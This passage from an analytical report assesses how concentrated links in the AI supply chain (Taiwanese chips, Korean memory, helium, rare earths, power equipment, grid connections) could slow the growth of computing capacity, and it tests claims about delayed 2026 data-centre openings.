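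For most middle-sized countries, it is probably sensible to rent most of their computing capacity and own enough for services that must not stop. At the UAE's price, an accelerator costs about $60,000 including its share of the building, so 10,000 would cost $600 million and draw 20 megawatts. That would let hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces keep using their existing models for several years after foreign supply was cut off, if the government also had local copies of the models and staff who could run them. It would not be enough to make the country a power in AI.

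## Which cut would slow AI most, and for how long

The table compares the main links in the supply chain. (M) marks figures from trade data, surveys, company reports or actual disruptions, and (E) marks estimates, some of them rough.

| Link | Concentration | Who or what could cut it | Time to survive | Time to recover | What a cut stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | TSMC makes about 90% (E) | China, an earthquake | Weeks to 3 months (E) | Months if the fabs survive (E), over 3 years to build one (M) | New capacity |
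| High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean makers have about 75% (E) | War in Korea, an accident | About 5 months (E) | 2 to 4 years (E) | New capacity |
| Helium | Qatar had 86% of Taiwan's imports (M) | War in the Gulf, exporters' bans | 3 to 6 months with recycling (E) | Under 5 months in 2026 (M) | New chips |
| Gallium | China makes 99% (M) | China | No shortfall in an 11-month American ban (M) | About 3 years (E) | Little, but new power supplies waste more energy |
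| Heavy rare earths | China separates about 99% (E) | China | 20 months so far for large manufacturers (M) | 2 years or more (E) | New equipment, later turbines due for overhaul |
| Large transformers | About 260 makers (M) | No single state | Only units already delivered (E) | 2.5 years or more (E) | New sites, and old ones whose transformer fails |
| Gas turbines | Three makers have over 80% (E) | The United States, Germany, Japan | Only units already delivered (E) | 5 years or more (E) | New sites, later turbines that need blades |
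| Grid connections | Usually one utility per area (M) | Regulators, courts, voters | None for a new site, hours to days on backup power for a running one (E) | 3 to 7 years for a new site (E) | New sites, or running ones in an outage |

The five months for memory assumes that accelerators already packaged keep shipping for about two months and take up to three more to install.

Almost every cut in the table leaves existing AI services running. Only a loss of electricity or fuel, or an attack on the site, would stop them within days.

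The rows aren't independent, because a war over Taiwan could stop chips, gallium and yttrium together. The transformer row also understates China's position, because substations also need electronics. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) puts Chinese manufacturers' share of essential grid components, such as inverters, batteries and control systems, at 70 to 90%. A commentary from Carnegie Mellon University warns against treating all of these as equally dangerous, because a country that tries to defend everything won't do it well.

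The largest cuts can be compared using the same stock model as for the blockade of Taiwan. It assumes that computing power would otherwise double every nine months and that 5% of accelerators fail each year. In the second case below, the world loses all South Korean HBM, and accelerator output falls to a quarter of its previous level because the American company Micron can supply only enough HBM for that many. In the third case, one-third of planned American sites can't get power equipment, so their accelerators go unused. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so this removes 24% of the world's new capacity.

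| Two-year cut | New capacity, as a share of normal | Total after 12 months, as a share of normal | Total after 24 months, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's chips | 10% | 45% | 23% |
| South Korean memory | 25% | 54% | 36% |
| Power equipment for a third of American sites | 76% | 85% | 79% |

Losing Taiwan's chips would slow AI most, and losing Korean memory would slow it almost as much. A power shortage would slow it much less, and the figures for that case still overstate the slowdown because owners could install some of the accelerators abroad.

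Accounting for probability changes the ranking. If a blockade has a 2% chance of starting in a given year, the average loss after 12 months is about 1% of expected computing power (2% × 55%). Power delays would reduce computing power by 15% if they were certain to happen, but people dispute whether close to a third of American sites are being held up.

### Did half of the data centres due in 2026 slip?

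The claim that half of American data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation comes from a global estimate. Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, found that 30 to 50% of global capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open before the end of the year. About 140 projects were due, with a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

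Bloomberg reported on 1 April that about 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity were due and 5 were under construction. Within days, other outlets reported that half of the country's data centres would be late or cancelled.

Even with the delays Sightline forecasts, 2026 could still be a record year. If 30 to 50% of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 slips, between 8 and 11 gigawatts would still open, compared with nearly 6 in 2025. Sightline's own analyst expected 2026 to beat 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Some delay is also normal. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 slipped.

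Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) give the sharpest rebuttal in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Using satellite images, they found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They say that most of the "delayed" projects were announcements without financing or equipment orders, which nobody should have expected to open in 2026. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for sites that North American cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones. However, they sell a database that competes with Sightline's, and the steadiness of their forecast doesn't show how many buildings have been finished.

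Chip sales offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, and says AI hardware does roughly 40% more work per watt each year. If computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, its power demand grows by

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8

At that rate, the accelerators sold in 2026 need about 24 gigawatts. The projects on Sightline's list could hold only two-thirds of them, even if every project opened on time. The list probably leaves out many smaller sites and accelerators that go into existing buildings. If it were complete, accelerators would be piling up in warehouses and buyers would be cutting their orders. But TSMC's N3 lines were full in the third quarter, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power from the second quarter to the third.

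No one can fully count the capacity that opened in 2026 until the year is over, but the partial evidence points to rapid growth. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, roughly 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. But OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April, out of more than 9 planned by 2029.

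The claim about half of American data centres is therefore probably wrong for projects that companies had financed and started, though it may be about right for projects announced in press releases.

When data center projects are delayed, the reasons are often unrelated to imported equipment. Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico was going to run on two gas plants. State officials found that the plants could emit far more nitrogen oxides than their proposed permits allowed, so Oracle switched to fuel cells in April. The gas pipeline then became the obstacle, after the state refused to let it cross public land. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, by contrast, late deliveries from suppliers caused about two months of the delay.

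CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) relays an April count in which only 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts due in 2027 were under construction. That is a weak warning sign, because a site due in late 2027 didn't need to have started by April 2026. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) reports a better one, citing figures from the property firm CBRE. North American capacity under construction fell by nearly 6% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, although only 1.4% of existing space was vacant. Fewer starts in 2025 would mean fewer openings in 2027.

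### Chips or power?

In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes the problem to grid connections rather than a lack of energy. The median power plant's wait for a connection has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips in stock that it couldn't plug in.

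TSMC's chairman, Wei, told analysts in January 2026 that the bottleneck was his company's wafers, not power. In June he told shareholders that it would be "a long time before we can meet customer demand", according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI had argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

Cloud companies' recent results don't show which shortage would slow AI most. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong cloud growth at both companies in October, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes the same combination of demand and spending at Amazon. These companies would be spending heavily whichever input was short. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, describes large buyers' commitments to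 reserve chips, but chips are the most expensive part of a data centre, so they would make up most of the commitments even if another input were scarcer.

Buyers can work around a power shortage more easily than a chip shortage, which is better evidence of which one limits AI. A company without a grid connection can buy engines or fuel cells, or move to another state, at a small extra cost compared with that of the accelerators, while a company without accelerators can only outbid someone else for them. Chips and memory therefore probably limit the world's total computing power in 2026, while power affects which companies can use the chips, where and how soon. Microsoft could not plug in the chips Nadella described, but another company could have.

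Chips probably won't remain the main limit for the rest of the decade. If power demand for AI kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would rise from about 54 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 97 a year later and 175 at the end of 2028. With a 72% share of that growth, the United States would have to supply about 56 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2028 alone, more than all the generating capacity it added in 2025. Most of what it added that year was solar panels and batteries, which can't run at full power all day. Either chip production will slow, perhaps because the industry lacks cleanrooms, or power will become the tighter limit by about 2028.

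Samantha Dart, a Goldman Sachs analyst, expects almost all American grids to lack critical spare capacity by 2030 and thinks this could let China pull ahead (Insurance Journal, 2026). RAND's June 2026 study starts from the finding that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years. It examines how weak points in the supply of electrical equipment for AI data centres could affect the American grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. Because the study concerns power equipment, it can't show whether chips would run short first.

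Part of the limit on power comes from rules, which a government can change faster than TSMC can build a fab. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* recommends better federal planning and permitting, faster routes through the queue for grid connections, technology that lets existing lines carry more power, and extra generation or cuts in demand during emergencies. It estimates that such reforms could materially increase the available power by 2030 if policymakers act quickly and together.

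### Will high prices end the shortages?

A sceptic can argue that equipment shortages are ordinary investment lags. Demand jumped and new factories take two or three years to build, but high profits are paying for them. Vertiv and Schneider, which make electrical equipment for data centres, now earn margins above 20%. Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers together make up less than 10% of a data centre's construction cost, so buyers can afford to pay more.

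According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, buyers are already adapting. They reserve equipment before construction begins, paying deposits of 10 to 15% for some on-site power systems. They use prefabricated modules that need fewer skilled workers on site. Some also quietly buy from Chinese manufacturers, which relieves the bottleneck but adds a geopolitical dependence.

Events since 2023 also support the sceptic's view. Mineral controls and the loss of Qatari helium raised prices without noticeably reducing the supply of accelerators. Epoch AI predicted in April that a long Hormuz crisis probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power, and so far that prediction has been right.

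But some shortages are lasting longer than the argument suggests. *Risk 6*, from MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, cites waits of more than seven years in some cases for equipment such as transformers and circuit breakers. Suppliers quote three to five years for the bushings, or insulated connectors, of tap changers made by the German firm Reinhausen, and a large transformer can't ship without these small parts.

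A crisis may also come before the new factories open. If the chance of a serious cut is p in any year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% a year, that is 14% over the three years a factory might take, while the industry still has no spare capacity.

The sceptic is probably right about transformers and turbines, which many companies or several friendly countries can make. The argument is much weaker for yttrium, which was so cheap before China restricted it that nobody had a financial reason to build a refinery. It is weakest for leading-edge chips, because TSMC has responded to high demand by building more plants in Taiwan than anywhere else. Enough such investment could end the wafer shortage but leave AI more exposed to a blockade.

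### How far efficiency softens a cut

More efficient chips help mainly when power is short. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 of 2020. An old data centre whose substation has no spare capacity could therefore get roughly three times the computing power from the same grid connection by replacing A100s with B200s. This requires new chips, so it would not help if Taiwan stopped exporting them.

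Better software can get more output from the chips already installed. One example is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens (words or parts of words) and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that it raises a system's total output by 60 to 100%. Most large AI companies probably use it already, so they couldn't get that gain again in a crisis. There is still some room for improvement. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips produces about 400,000 tokens a second in practice, compared with 640,000 in an idealised calculation.

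Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying the stock of computing power by this gain gives a rough measure of what the world can do with its chips:

effective computing power = computing power × 2^(t/8)

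where t is the number of months since the cut began. After a two-year loss of Taiwan's chips, the stock would be 143 instead of 618, taking the starting level as 100. Algorithms would be eight times as efficient, so effective computing power would be 1,144. Without a cut, the world would have reached that level after about 15 months. If the shortage itself halved the pace of algorithmic progress, effective computing power would be only about 404 (143 × 2^(24/16)). The world without a cut, still improving its algorithms at the usual pace, would have reached that level in less than nine months.

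| Assumption about algorithms | Delay after a two-year cut |
|---|---|
| No improvement, with or without the cut | 19 months |
| Half the usual pace during the cut, the usual pace without it | 15 months |
| The usual pace, with or without the cut | 9 months |

Efficiency could therefore halve the delay, but the world would still have only 23% of the effective computing power it would have had without the cut, because algorithms would have improved in that case too. The half-pace case may be closer to the truth, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which in a shortage would compete with paying customers for the same accelerators. But a shortage would also give researchers a stronger reason to make algorithms more efficient.

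Growing demand also limits the benefit. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that users want grows about tenfold. Both figures are uncertain, and part of the growth in demand comes from efficiency, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. If the trends continue, Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise while everyday users move to smaller ones, which should soon match today's best. A supply cut would also push users toward smaller models. A hospital could probably still afford a model as good as its current one, while the newest models went to whoever could pay the most.
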